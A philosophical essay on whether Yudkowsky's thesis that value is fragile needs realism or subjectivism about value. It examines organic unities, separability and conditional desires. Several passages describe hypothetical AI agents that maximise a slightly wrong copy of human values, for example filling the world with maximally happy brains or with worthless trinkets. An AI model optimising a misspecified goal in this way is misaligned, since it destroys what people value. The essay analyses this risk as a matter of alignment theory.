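# Does fragile value look the same whether wholes are valuable in themselves or because they are preferred?

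## The fragility thesis and why holism matters to it

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future could keep most of what people care about, lose one element, and therefore be worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, put it forward in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. His central claim is that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals) "will contain almost nothing of worth". The thesis bears on an older philosophical dispute over whether things are good whatever anyone thinks of them or good because somebody prefers them.

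Yudkowsky supports it with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all of human value but lacks one part. The first lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. The second has the right feelings but does not care whether they are about anything, so it feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these. The third cares about everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is least sure of this last case. He does not know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. He accepts that many of the possible losses would still leave a future worth having, and claims only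 that more than one of them would, by itself, prevent this.

These cases appeal to the reader's reaction, and not every reader reacts as Yudkowsky does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who discusses the cases in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, reports that some of his friends endorse values that would permit endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of optimal experiences with no contact with reality. They might come to agree with Yudkowsky on reflection, but Carlsmith considers such robust convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

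### Three claims in one essay

*Value is Fragile* runs together three claims that need quite different things to be true.

The sensitivity claim is that some small changes to a good future remove nearly all its value. The claim is only about how good various futures are, so it can be true even if nobody builds a machine or makes a mistake. It holds if two futures are close together by some reasonable measure, but one is very good and the other is nearly worthless.

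The misspecification claim is that strongly pursuing a slightly wrong copy of human values yields a future with almost no value. In *Complexity of value*, a later reference article, Yudkowsky imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. He suggests that an AI with 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance because the missing bytes specified that there must be a conscious observer. This requires both that bad futures lie close to good ones and that the agent ends up in a bad one, which depends on how much power it has. A little more freedom can make a person happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom. A very powerful agent with the same goal would do better, by its own standard, with many brains set to maximum happiness, and it would have no use for freedom.

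The closest thing to a general argument for misspecification is called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. In Carlsmith's version, the true standard and the slightly wrong standard are correlated over a limited range of options. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where the correlation may break down. If it does, the future that scores highest on the wrong standard is no better, in expectation, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is not worth much. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, since it leaves open when and why the correlation fails.

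Misspecification can do damage even where value is not sensitive. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. A good life takes one unit, a worthless trinket takes a thousandth of a unit, and the true value of a future is the number of good lives in it. This value is not sensitive, since moving one unit from lives to trinkets loses only 1% of it. Now suppose an agent controls the resources, and its copy of these values is right about lives but also gives each trinket a hundredth of the worth of a life. By that copy, a hundred lives score 100 and a hundred thousand trinkets score 1,000, so the agent makes only trinkets and the true value is zero.

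The forecast claim, that futures not shaped by human values will in fact contain almost nothing of worth, requires the most assumptions. Human values have to be rare among the minds that might come to control the future, and good things have to be unlikely to appear unless somebody who values them works to bring them about. Yudkowsky argues for both. He thinks the human kind of boredom is a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and that most possible maximisers would explore only as far as efficiency required and then exploit the best option they had found, over and over. He fears a universe tiled with paperclips, not strangeness as such. If things go right, he expects a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share.

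A theory of what makes futures good may be able to explain sensitivity on its own. Getting from sensitivity to misspecification or to the forecast also requires facts about agents and what they are likely to do.

### How small a change, and how large a loss

"Almost nothing" needs a scale, which Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define in *No Easy Eutopia*. Extinction with no morally valuable successor counts as 0. The best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two, and gambles with other odds define the other values in between.

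On this scale, the verdict on the three minds is severe. Valuing the replaying mind's future at 0.01 implies that a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than endless replay for certain. Someone could find the replay deeply disappointing and still refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a milder claim, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best ones. A future worth 0.3 doesn't achieve most of that value, but it would be odd to call it almost worthless.

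It is harder to say how large the change is. Each of the three minds has the values of a good mind with one omission. But the future it creates may differ from a good future nearly everywhere, since a galaxy that replays one moment shares almost no events with a galaxy of varied lives. Anyone who uses the cases as evidence for the sensitivity claim therefore has to say in what respect the two *futures* are close.

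Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had a related doubt. As Carlsmith reports it, she thought the three cases were rather specific sorts of "slightly different", because each leaves something out altogether. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learned about faces from examples would also get them somewhat wrong, but most of its faces would probably still look like faces. This objection seems right, but it leaves the sensitivity claim standing. That claim requires only that *some* small errors are fatal, which three omissions can establish even though they are poor evidence about a typical error. Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in the passage about the 1,000 bytes, where he says that value falls off rapidly as the definition mutates, without restricting this to particular mutations.

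Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied to Grace that the debate's question was incomplete because it didn't specify a process. On his account, fragility measures how much the desirability of an outcome changes when something, such as a powerful agent's goals, is altered, given a particular starting point and dynamics. The same flawed copy of human values might ruin the future if an agent maximised it without restraint, but do much less harm if the agent optimised it only mildly. A third participant preferred to leave out the process and ask under which measure of distance value is fragile. Two things that look alike to a human may be far apart in another representation of the world, so a "small" difference has no fixed meaning until the measure is specified.

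Turner's definition suits misspecification, where much depends on the process. For sensitivity, the question about distance is better, though some answers to it are useless. If the distance between two futures is the difference in their value, then no small change can cause a large loss, and the thesis is false by definition. A measure that counts features avoids this problem. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes consciousness, "knowledge and true opinions", "adventure and novelty", friendship, beauty and freedom. On this measure, two futures are close if they differ in only one feature on the list.

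The replaying mind then lacks only novelty, and the unconscious optimiser lacks only consciousness. The mind with the empty feelings fits this pattern less well. It has lost knowledge, love and friendship, which counts as a single loss only if "contact with reality" is a single feature. So the counting is partly a matter of convention, and a critic could fairly ask for a defence of it.

### Realism, subjectivism and holism

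A *whole state* is a complete way things could go, such as an entire future, rather than one feature of it. An everyday analogy is a whole evening out, including the meal, the company and the journey home. A *value function* is a rule that gives each whole state a number for how good it is, as a guest might rate the evening out of ten without rating the food and the company separately.

*Realism* about value is the view that what is good does not depend on anyone's attitudes to it. *Subjectivism* is the view that what is good depends on what some subject or subjects prefer, either as they actually are or under ideal conditions. There is a helpful illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. A certain diamond is made of carbon, and it would still be carbon if everybody thought otherwise. The same diamond is worth $1,000, and it would not be if everybody thought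 otherwise. Realists take goodness to resemble the carbon and subjectivists take it to resemble the price. (Many philosophers reserve the word "subjectivism" for a narrower thesis, that a person who calls stealing wrong is reporting their own disapproval of it. The dispute about fragility concerns the wider view.)

A realist about value can think that pain is bad even though it exists only in minds, and that a future without consciousness would be worthless. But the realist denies that consciousness matters *because* somebody wants it. Yudkowsky's remark that a universe with no one to bear witness to it "might as well not be" is about what a good future has to contain, so realists and subjectivists can both accept it, even though it can sound like subjectivism.

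*Holism* about value is the view that the value of a whole state is not fixed by adding up the values its parts have separately. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. The debate over futures concerns intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Saying that novelty is useful because it keeps people alert therefore does not show that it has this kind of value.

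Holism matters here because Yudkowsky's verdicts are hard to reconcile with the view that a future's value is the sum of what its features contribute. Suppose that view were true, that no feature contributed negative value, and that removing novelty from a good future left 1% of the total. Novelty must then have supplied 99%. If removing consciousness also leaves 1%, consciousness must have supplied 99% too, and together they come to 198% of the total. So at most one feature could be such that losing it removes nearly all the value, and Yudkowsky insists that there is more than one. A defender of the additive view could allow negative contributions and say that what remains after each loss includes something bad enough to cancel the good. But it is hard to see what that would be for the replaying mind, whose one experience is by stipulation superb.

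Multiplication avoids this difficulty. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of a future is the product of several scores between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.01 on a fifth has an average score of about 0.8 but a value of 0.01. If all five scores are drawn at random, the expected average is a half, but the expected value is about 0.03. The model assumes the disputed interaction between features, so it is evidence that fragility is coherent, but not that human values work this way.

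Anyone who shares the three verdicts therefore has some reason to be a holist. It is much less clear that they also have a reason to be a subjectivist. People who hold the fragility thesis have tended to deny realism. According to Carlsmith, anti-realism is central to Yudkowsky's expectation that other minds will not reason their way to human values. On this view, contact with reality corrects false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a mistaken goal. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can settle whether value is complex without first settling on a metaethics, a theory of what claims about value are about.

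But realists can also explain the three cases, by appealing to organic unities, the philosopher G. E. Moore's name for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. A life of varied, genuine and conscious discovery might be such a whole, worth a great deal even though its parts are worth very little separately, whatever anyone prefers. If so, the thesis seems not to need subjectivism. A subjectivist can reply that people have preferences over whole states too. A person may want novelty, truth and consciousness together but care little for any of them without the rest, which makes the same futures nearly worthless by that person's standards. If such preferences can explain the cases as well as organic unities do, holism favours neither side.

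## Organic unities: holism when value does not depend on attitudes

Moore set out the principle of organic unities in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to this principle, we should not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He goes further and thinks it certain that two good things can be so related that the pair is worth "immensely" more than the sum of their values, and that a good thing combined with an indifferent one can be worth immensely more than the good thing alone. It even seems to him that a whole of great value could consist entirely of indifferent things.

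His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thinks a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, and perhaps none, but being conscious of it is worth a great deal. Consciousness alone can't account for the difference, because people are conscious of things all day and much of that consciousness is worth next to nothing. A bad object can't always explain the low value, since the object may be neutral, such as a stretch of grey carpet. So the value of seeing something beautiful cannot be the value of the object plus the value of consciousness.

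The argument is that consciousness in general has little value because being conscious of the carpet has little value. This follows only if consciousness is worth the same in front of a carpet as in front of a painting. Moore openly accepted that premise, but other holists reject it.

Moore also distinguished the parts of a good thing from the means to it. The good thing could in principle exist without the means, such as the train that brought the visitor to the gallery, but not without its parts. This is close to what a realist wants to say about a future that has lost novelty or consciousness. But it leaves open how much the remainder is worth, since what remains is not the whole that Moore called valuable but may be something else that is valuable too.

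Moore's holism does not make value depend on attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he took goodness to be a simple, unanalysable property and thought that the best things are good independently of people's attitudes to them. One of those things, the appreciation of beauty, includes an attitude, since it combines awareness of beautiful qualities with enjoyment or admiration of them. But on Moore's view, the whole is good even if nobody has a preference about whether it exists.

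### The isolation test

Anyone who thinks that wholes and parts have different values needs a way to find out what those values are. Moore's method was to ask whether things would still be good "if they existed by themselves, in absolute isolation", and to compare two things by how good each would be alone. He used this method against the view that only states of consciousness are good. He asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and an ugly one, both without minds, and to judge whether it would be better for the beautiful one to exist.

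Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, accepts Noah Lemos's correction to this method. Strictly speaking, nothing can exist alone. John's being pleased, for example, requires John and a time at which he is pleased. But a person can isolate John's being pleased in thought, by ignoring what caused it, what followed from it and what it was part of.

Even the corrected test works only for someone who agrees with Moore that a thing's intrinsic value depends entirely on what the thing is like in itself. If surroundings can alter value, a judgement about a thing considered alone covers only one special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* counts this as a drawback of letting value vary with surroundings, because the theorist can no longer use Moore's method to find out what is intrinsically good.

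### Where the extra value goes

On Moore's strict view of intrinsic value, a part of an organic unity must have the same value inside the whole as outside it, because it is the same thing in both places. Any difference between the total value and the sum of the parts' values must therefore belong to the whole. Moore called this difference the value of the whole "as a whole", and he called the total its value "on the whole". If two parts are worth *a* and *b*, and the whole as a whole is worth *c*, the total is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* can be negative.

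On the rival account, the parts themselves can change in value when they are combined. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, credits Christine Korsgaard with defending this account as conditional value. Kant was a forerunner, since he thought happiness intrinsically good only in a person with a good will. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. On this account, the whole needs no extra value of its own, because the changed values of the parts already explain the difference.

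Campbell Brown's *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) uses a simple formal model to show why a holist has to make some such choice. Let V(*x*) be the value of a thing by itself, and let V(*x* in *w*) be its value as a part of a whole *w*. Invariabilism is the claim that a thing has the same value in every whole as it has by itself, so V(*x* in *w*) = V(*x*). Additivism is the claim that the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have in it. If *w* consists of two non-overlapping parts, *x* and *y*, then V(*w*) = V(*x* in *w*) + V(*y* in *w*). Together, these claims imply that V(*w*) = V(*x*) + V(*y*). This is atomism, the view that the value of every whole is the sum of the values its parts have by themselves.

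Brown regards atomism as absurd, so at least one of the two claims has to go. Moore keeps invariabilism and gives up additivism. Dancy gives up invariabilism. He could then have kept additivism, but Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore’s Value Invariabilism vs Dancy’s Variabilism*, points out that he rejects it as well, because he thinks a part can contribute less to a whole than the value it has there. (Some writers call only Dancy's view holism and count Moore as an atomist, on the ground that his parts never change value. On the definition used in the previous section, both are holists.)

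### Pleasure at another's pain

The standard test case is malicious pleasure. Suppose John enjoys the fact that Mary is in pain. If a pleasure like his, considered alone, is worth +2 and her pain is worth −5, the total is −3, which is less bad than the −5 of her pain alone. The additive view therefore implies that John improves the situation by enjoying Mary's pain, which few people believe.

Suppose instead that the situation is worth −7. Both kinds of holist can get this figure.

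| | John's pleasure | Mary's pain | The whole as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | +2 | −5 | nothing | −3 |
| Moore: parts keep their value | +2 | −5 | −4 | −7 |
| Korsgaard and Dancy: parts can change | −2 | −5 | nothing | −7 |

On Moore's account, John's pleasure is still good, but it belongs to a combination bad enough to outweigh that good. On the other account, the pleasure itself is bad in this setting, though the same amount of pleasure at a friend's good news would have been worth +2.

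The agreement does not depend on these numbers. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, observes that the other account can reach the same total as Moore's by changing the values of the parts instead of finding value in the whole. Adding *c* to the value of one part converts Moore's account into the other. In the opposite direction, *c* is what the parts are worth together minus what they are worth alone, which in John's case is −7 − (−3) = −4.

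The translation also shows how the accounts differ, because somebody who adds *c* to a part has to choose which part. The total would also be −7 if John's pleasure stayed at +2 and the value of Mary's pain fell to −9 because somebody was enjoying it. A defender of varying values therefore has to explain why the value of the pleasure changes and the value of the pain does not. Moore does not have to explain this, since he places the badness in the combination.

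Hurka thinks each account describes some cases more naturally than the other. When a long effort succeeds, people normally say that the effort itself was worth more, which fits the view that the parts change in value. Equality fits Moore's account better. If two people are equally happy, neither person's happiness is better for it, so any value in the equality must lie in the relation between them. Deserved punishment, if there is such a thing, also seems to fit Moore's account. If a wrongdoer's pain turned from bad to good, the right response would be simple pleasure. Hurka thinks the right response is sombre, which makes sense if the pain is still bad as pain.

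Brown prefers Moore's account partly because it is simpler, since it does not give a thing a separate value in every context. Fletcher replies that Moore's account reduces the number of values only by increasing the number of things that have them. In his example, A is pleased because he believes that B admires him. For Dancy this is one pleasure, whose value varies with what B really thinks of A. For Moore the pleasure's value is fixed, so he needs separate wholes for B's admiration, indifference and loathing. Fletcher concludes that the two views are about equally complex, and that Dancy's may be better because it keeps the objects that people took themselves to be judging. Dancy and Brown also draw opposite conclusions from a link between values and reasons.

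I don't think we need to settle any of this to assess fragility, because the thesis is about how much whole futures are worth and how much of that value remains when something is missing.

### From organic unity to fragility

Both accounts can accept that the difference a part makes is the value of the whole with the part minus the value of what remains without it. John's pleasure makes a difference of −2, because the situation is worth −7 with it and −5 without it, wherever the badness is located. In these terms, organic unities can have three effects that matter for fragile value.

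- A part can be worthless without its partner. Hurka reads John Stuart Mill's theory of "higher pleasures" in this way. Reading poetry without enjoying it adds nothing to a life, and pleasure by itself adds little, but enjoying the poetry adds a great deal.
- A part can turn from good to bad. A pleasure that improves one situation makes another worse, as John's does. Strictly, Moore would deny that the pleasure itself becomes bad, but he can agree that the situation would be better without it. Somebody who put a future together by collecting features that are each good alone could therefore make it worse with an addition.
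- The loss of one part can remove nearly all the value. This is the effect that the sensitivity claim needs.

Holism alone does not make value fragile, because the value of an organic unity can be very close to the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that looking at a painting and listening to a piece of music are worth 10 each, and that the variety adds 1. The pair is an organic unity because its total value is 21 rather than 20. Without the music, 10 remains, or about 48% of the total. On the additive view, 50% would have remained, and a difference that small does not make the value fragile.

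Suppose a whole has two parts, and losing either would leave no more than 1% of the total value. Then neither part can be worth more than 1% by itself, and at least 98% of the total must be *c*, the value that the whole has as a whole. Moore's claim about "immensely" greater value allows for such cases, and the consciousness of beauty may be one of them. But that claim is about the size of *c*, while the principle of organic unities is only that *c* is not always zero.

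A future has many more than two parts, which makes the requirement harder to meet. If novelty disappears, knowledge, friendship, beauty and consciousness may all remain and still be related to one another in ways that matter. These goods would form a smaller whole, which could have a large value as a whole. A realist who thinks that such a future is nearly worthless must therefore add that this smaller whole is nearly worthless too. To explain why any of several omissions would have this result, the realist must say the same about the combination that each one leaves behind. This requires the stronger premise that the main human goods are worth very little unless all, or nearly all, of the relevant ones are present together.

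Moore made a weaker claim about contact with reality. He thought that admiring beauty that really exists is significantly better than admiring the same beauty in imagination, and that the separate value of the beautiful thing doesn't explain the whole difference. This is an organic unity, and it bears on the mind with empty feelings that Yudkowsky describes. But something can be significantly worse than the best without being close to worthless. In Fletcher's example, which uses illustrative numbers, A's pleasure together with B's real admiration is worth +20, and the same pleasure together with B's indifference is worth +3. The loss is heavy, but the 15% of the value that survives without the admiration is more than "almost nothing".

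Moore moved towards the severe verdict on consciousness. He first held that a beautiful world without minds would be better than an ugly one. Later in *Principia Ethica* he allowed that unseen beauty might have little value or none, and in *Ethics* (1912) he took all intrinsic goods to involve consciousness. He accepted the principle of organic unities throughout *Principia*, so his doubts about unseen beauty did not come from it.

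Variety is the element missing from endless replay. Heathwood mentions a life whose days differ, which some philosophers consider better than a life of identical days even when each day is equally good. Critics answer that variety may be good only because it prevents boredom, which is hard to rule out in ordinary lives. But the replaying mind cannot be bored, so if variety mattered only for that reason, the mind would lose nothing without it. A realist who condemns the replay therefore needs variety to have very large value in itself.

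### Zimmerman's case against organic unities

All of this assumes that organic unities exist, which Zimmerman doubts. His main example is again John's pleasure at Mary's pain, but he sets the actual pain aside because John could take the same malicious pleasure in a pain he merely imagines. Zimmerman assumes that John's being pleased at Mary's pain is bad and gives this state a value of −10. One part of the state is simply John's being pleased. If that part has a value of +5 and no other part has any value, the parts add up to +5. The state must then have a value of −15 as a whole to bring the total to −10, so it is an organic unity.

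Zimmerman thinks the mistake lies in the +5. "John is pleased" leaves out what he is pleased about, so it fits both innocent and cruel pleasures. If something is good, it is fitting to welcome it for its own sake. But when John gloats, there is nothing to welcome, not even the bare fact that he is pleased. Nor is it fitting to regret this bare fact or to be indifferent to it. Zimmerman concludes that it has no value, which is different from having a value of zero. He calls such states evaluatively inadequate, because their descriptions leave out too much for anyone to evaluate them.

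He introduced the idea to handle more than malicious pleasure. On a simple hedonism, a pleasure's value is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure of duration 10 and intensity 5 is worth 50. The bare fact that John is pleased specifies neither number, so it is reasonable to give that fact no value at all.

Zimmerman then makes value additive again by summing only the values of "basic" states, which have value although none of their parts do. Without this restriction, he would count the same evil again under the description "John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting", and again if John was smoking a cigar. In the earlier example with real pain, his method could assign −5 to Mary's pain and −2 to John's pleasure at it. The total is then −7, with no additional value for the whole as a whole.

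Lemos objected that if "John is pleased" and "Jane is in pain" both lack value, nobody has grounds to prefer John's state to Jane's for its own sake, although surely one should. Zimmerman answers that the preference is really for the fuller states behind those descriptions, such as a pleasure with a definite length and intensity. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a very natural preference is not about what it seems to be about. In *A Defense of Organic Unities* (2015), Lemos continues to defend Moore's position against the appeal to evaluative inadequacy.

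I think compassion gives Moore's side a better reply. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain. Many philosophers consider this good, or at least better than not caring, but Jane's suffering still seems bad. It is fitting both to approve of her compassion and to regret her suffering. Zimmerman once treated compassion the same way as malicious pleasure, but he now considers that a mistake. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jane's pain has a bad value of its own even though the whole is good. To avoid an organic unity, he needs some other part to balance the pain, and he suggests the state of Jane's experiencing an *appropriate* emotion.

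But the emotion is appropriate because of how it relates to Mary's pain. Treating that relation as one more item in the sum seems only to rename what Moore called the value of the whole as a whole. W. D. Ross, an early defender of organic unities, had already objected that the fact that elements stand in certain relations cannot fairly be counted as a further element. Zimmerman thinks that Ross's point is less clear for states than for ordinary objects. He also admits that he has no argument for his own treatment of compassion and says only that he knows of no good reason to reject it. He concludes only that Moore was too quick to call the existence of organic unities certain.

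Even if Zimmerman is right that there are no organic unities, value can still be fragile. His method does not settle how much detail a state must include before it has any value. At one extreme, he describes a view on which the only thing with value at any time is the entire actual world. He suspects that this view goes too far, but his argument against organic unities does not rule it out. A realist could therefore say that varied, genuine and conscious discovery is a basic good with no valuable parts. A future that replayed one moment would lack that good and would have only the value of its own basic states, which might be very little. The loss would be just as large as before. Zimmerman himself notes that the two sides usually agree about the value of the wholes, and he is not sure that anything of real significance depends on who is right.

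### Defining organic unities by order

Moore's definition compares the value of a whole with a sum, so it presupposes that values can be meaningfully added. Erik Carlson proposes a definition that needs only comparisons of better and worse. It relies on a condition called monotonicity, under which one thing is better than another exactly when it is still better after the same third thing is joined to each. Length meets this condition, since a longer plank is still longer after an identical plank is attached to each. Carlson defines an organic unity as a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity.

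An example from Roderick Chisholm shows how a violation can happen. Looking at a certain painting is slightly better than hearing a certain piece of music. But someone who is also going to look at a second painting, exactly like the first, may do better to choose the music, for the sake of variety. Fixed, additive values cannot reproduce this, because adding the same amount to both sides still leaves the painting with the higher total. Similarly, John's being pleased is better than his feeling nothing when each is considered alone (+2 against 0), but worse when Mary is in pain (−7 against −5).

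A defender of varying values might try to preserve monotonicity by saying that the music becomes more valuable next to the second painting. Carlson replies that it is just as reasonable to say that the second painting becomes more valuable next to the music, which would not preserve monotonicity. Punishment is a harder case for this defence. Suppose Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes and only Beth is punished. It is better for her punishment to accompany her own crime than Alf's. Preserving monotonicity would then require saying that punishing Beth makes her crime less bad than his. It is more natural to say that both crimes are as bad as they were, and that her punishment is less bad because she was guilty.

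Carlson's definition does not distinguish the severe losses that fragility requires from slight ones. Chisholm's example violates monotonicity even if the choice between the painting and the music makes almost no difference. The product model from the previous section satisfies monotonicity when every score is above zero, because raising one score then always improves the future, whatever the other scores are. Yet a single very low score still removes nearly all the value. Detecting such a loss requires knowing how much better one whole is than another, which a ranking alone does not show.

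## Preferences over whole states: holism when value depends on attitudes

A subjectivist can be a holist only if the preferences that fix value are about whole states and do not reduce to separate preferences about parts. In a blog post, *Is Evaluation Holistic?* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell asked whether people build their ranking of whole worlds out of particular desires, such as a desire for novelty and a desire for friendship, or whether the ranking comes first and the particular desires are abstractions from it.

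On Liz Harman's analysis of desire, which Chappell reports, a person desires P, all things considered, if and only if they prefer the nearest world where P is true to the nearest world where P is false. (The nearest world is the one most like the actual world.) Suppose a gardener, after a dry month, prefers the nearest world with rain this afternoon to the nearest world without it. The gardener then wants rain. If the garden had already flooded, the nearest world with rain would be worse than the nearest world without it, and the gardener would not want rain, even with the same ranking of worlds.

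Chappell worried that desires would then no longer have numerical strengths. But he thought this might not matter, because we can assign numerical values to whole worlds instead. We can then compare options by the average value of the worlds that might result, weighted by probability. We could still measure how much the gardener wants rain by subtracting the value of the dry world from the value of the wet one, but the difference would change after a flood.

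Other theorists start from "partial" preferences, such as a preference between two designs for a building on grounds of cost or beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), those who recognise partial preferences usually think that these determine the total preference. Adding them up requires strong assumptions about their independence. If we use only the ranking on each aspect, without numbers, then no rule for combining the rankings meets four plausible conditions and also yields a complete and transitive total ranking, as Steedman and Krause showed in 1986.

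Whether preferences are holistic does not depend on whether a person starts with whole worlds or with separate concerns. Someone could rank whole worlds directly and still get the ranking that adding up the values of their features would give, while someone else could start with separate concerns and combine them by multiplication. A commenter on Chappell's post had in mind judgements that affect one another, as when disgust at a joke stops a person from finding it funny, with the overall judgement coming last. Fragility depends on whether the finished ranking reduces to separate preferences about features, which can be tested.

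### Separability

A feature is *separable* when the ranking of its variants stays the same however the other features are set. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, gives the example of a diner who prefers a sandwich with cheese to one without, whether the meat is ham or beef, so cheese is separable from meat. Gloves are not separable in this way, because whether someone prefers to get a left or a right glove depends on which one they already have.

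(Weirich's own definition is slightly stricter, because it also requires agreement with how the person ranks the variants on their own. A person might prefer less pepper when tasting it alone but more pepper on every salad. Pepper is then separable on the definition above but not on his.)

Now consider somebody who cares about novelty only if there is someone conscious to experience it. The numbers are illustrative.

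| Whole state | Value |
|---|---|
| Conscious and varied | 100 |
| Conscious and repetitive | 1 |
| Unconscious and varied | 0 |
| Unconscious and repetitive | 0 |

Consciousness is separable here because adding it improves both a varied state (from 0 to 100) and a repetitive one (from 0 to 1). Novelty is not separable, because this person prefers variety to repetition if somebody is conscious and is otherwise indifferent between them.

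No choice of numbers can represent this ranking as a sum. If value were additive, replacing repetition with variety would add the same amount in both halves of the table. But it must add something in the top half, where the person prefers variety, and nothing in the bottom half, where the person is indifferent. So the preference between whole states doesn't reduce to one preference about consciousness and another about novelty. This preference also makes value sensitive to the loss of either feature, since losing novelty removes 99% of the best state's value and losing consciousness removes all of it.

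Additivity requires more than the separability of each feature by itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains this in a textbook chapter also called *Separability*. Suppose that among flats at £500 a month, you prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach, but that at £400 you prefer the beach flat. Other things being equal, you might still always prefer a larger flat, and always prefer the centre. But your ranking of *combinations* of size and location depends on the rent, so size and location are not separable as a group. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a sum if and only if every group of features is separable. The theorem requires at least three features that matter, and a further technical condition if there are uncountably many combinations.

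Value can be fragile even when a ranking passes Debreu's test, as it does in the product model when every score is above zero. Suppose each missing feature multiplied a state's value by a hundredth, so that the four states in the table were worth 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001. Both features would then be separable, because the base-10 logarithms of these values, 0, −2, −2 and −4, keep the states in the same order and simply add −2 for each missing feature. But losing either feature would still remove 99% of the original value.

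Preferences about gambles, which Moorhouse and MacAskill use to define their scale, can justify using the original numbers rather than their logarithms. Frank Ramsey pioneered the use of such preferences to measure how strongly somebody prefers one outcome to another. Weirich distinguishes ordinal separability, which preserves only the order, from metric separability, which also preserves the shape of the value function. In his example, more apples always make a basket better, but they add less when the basket has more bananas. A subjectivist can therefore explain fragility with preferences that fail ordinal separability, as in the table, or with preferences that fail only metric separability, as with the baskets.

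Without additivity, preferences can be much more complicated. In an exercise, Schwarz imagines an agent who cares about ten independent yes-or-no features. These can be combined in 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 ways, so describing the agent's values could take up to 1,024 numbers. If value is additive, 20 numbers are always enough, one for the presence and one for the absence of each feature. With 20 features, the maximum is over a million without additivity and 40 with it. But a holist's preferences can be far simpler than the maximum allows. Multiplying the ten features' scores instead of adding them also takes only 20 numbers, and "novelty counts only if somebody is conscious" is a short rule.

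### Are the features described wrongly?

Schwarz responds differently to rankings that fail the test. He would expect more happiness always to be an improvement for someone who has a basic desire for it, as long as everything else they care about stays the same. So if a feature is not separable, perhaps the list has left out something that the person basically desires. For example, someone who likes to drink wine, but not every day, cares about how the glasses are spaced as well as about having wine on particular days.

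In the table, this suggests replacing "novelty" with "novelty that somebody experiences". Consciousness is then worth 1 and experienced novelty 99, so value is additive after all. The conscious, varied state has both and gets 100, the conscious, repetitive state gets 1, and the unconscious states get 0.

Elsewhere, Schwarz says he regards additivity as a constraint on how to think about value systematically rather than a substantive hypothesis. This seems a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes additivity too easy to achieve. If features can be described in any way, a whole state can count as a single feature, and every value function is a sum with one term. Additivity rules something out only if the features are fixed beforehand, for example by Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake.

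Redescription also doesn't change the losses. Experienced novelty requires consciousness, so a future without consciousness loses both the 1 and the 99. The values of the new features add up, but the features are no longer independent. Zimmerman's attempt to do without organic unities had the same result on the realist side.

### Conditional desires and useful means

"I want novelty only if somebody is conscious" could also express a conditional desire. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), Chappell discusses a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that desire relates a person to two propositions, the object of the desire and the condition under which it applies. Suppose you want an ice cream later if you still feel like one. If you no longer feel like one and don't get one, your desire has been cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated.

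Suppose a desire for novelty is conditional on consciousness in this way and is the only desire that matters. Let satisfaction count as +1, frustration as −1 and cancellation as 0. The conscious, varied state then scores +1, the conscious, repetitive state scores −1, and both unconscious states score 0. This ranking also fails the separability test, but it implies that ending all consciousness would be better than endless repetition, whereas the person in the table regards the loss of consciousness as the worst thing that could happen. A conditional desire gives a person no reason to bring about its condition, just as wanting ice cream if you feel like it gives you no reason to make yourself feel like it.

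Harman suspects that many apparently conditional desires are unconditional ones that nobody thought through. A child who wants to be a fireman may assume they will still want this as an adult. In *theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell replies that treating the desire as conditional neatly explains why an adult who has lost interest in fighting fires is no worse off for having another job. This disagreement matters for the evidence about fragility because people who say they want novelty may have taken consciousness for granted. Learning how they would rank a future without consciousness requires asking them to compare conscious and unconscious futures directly.

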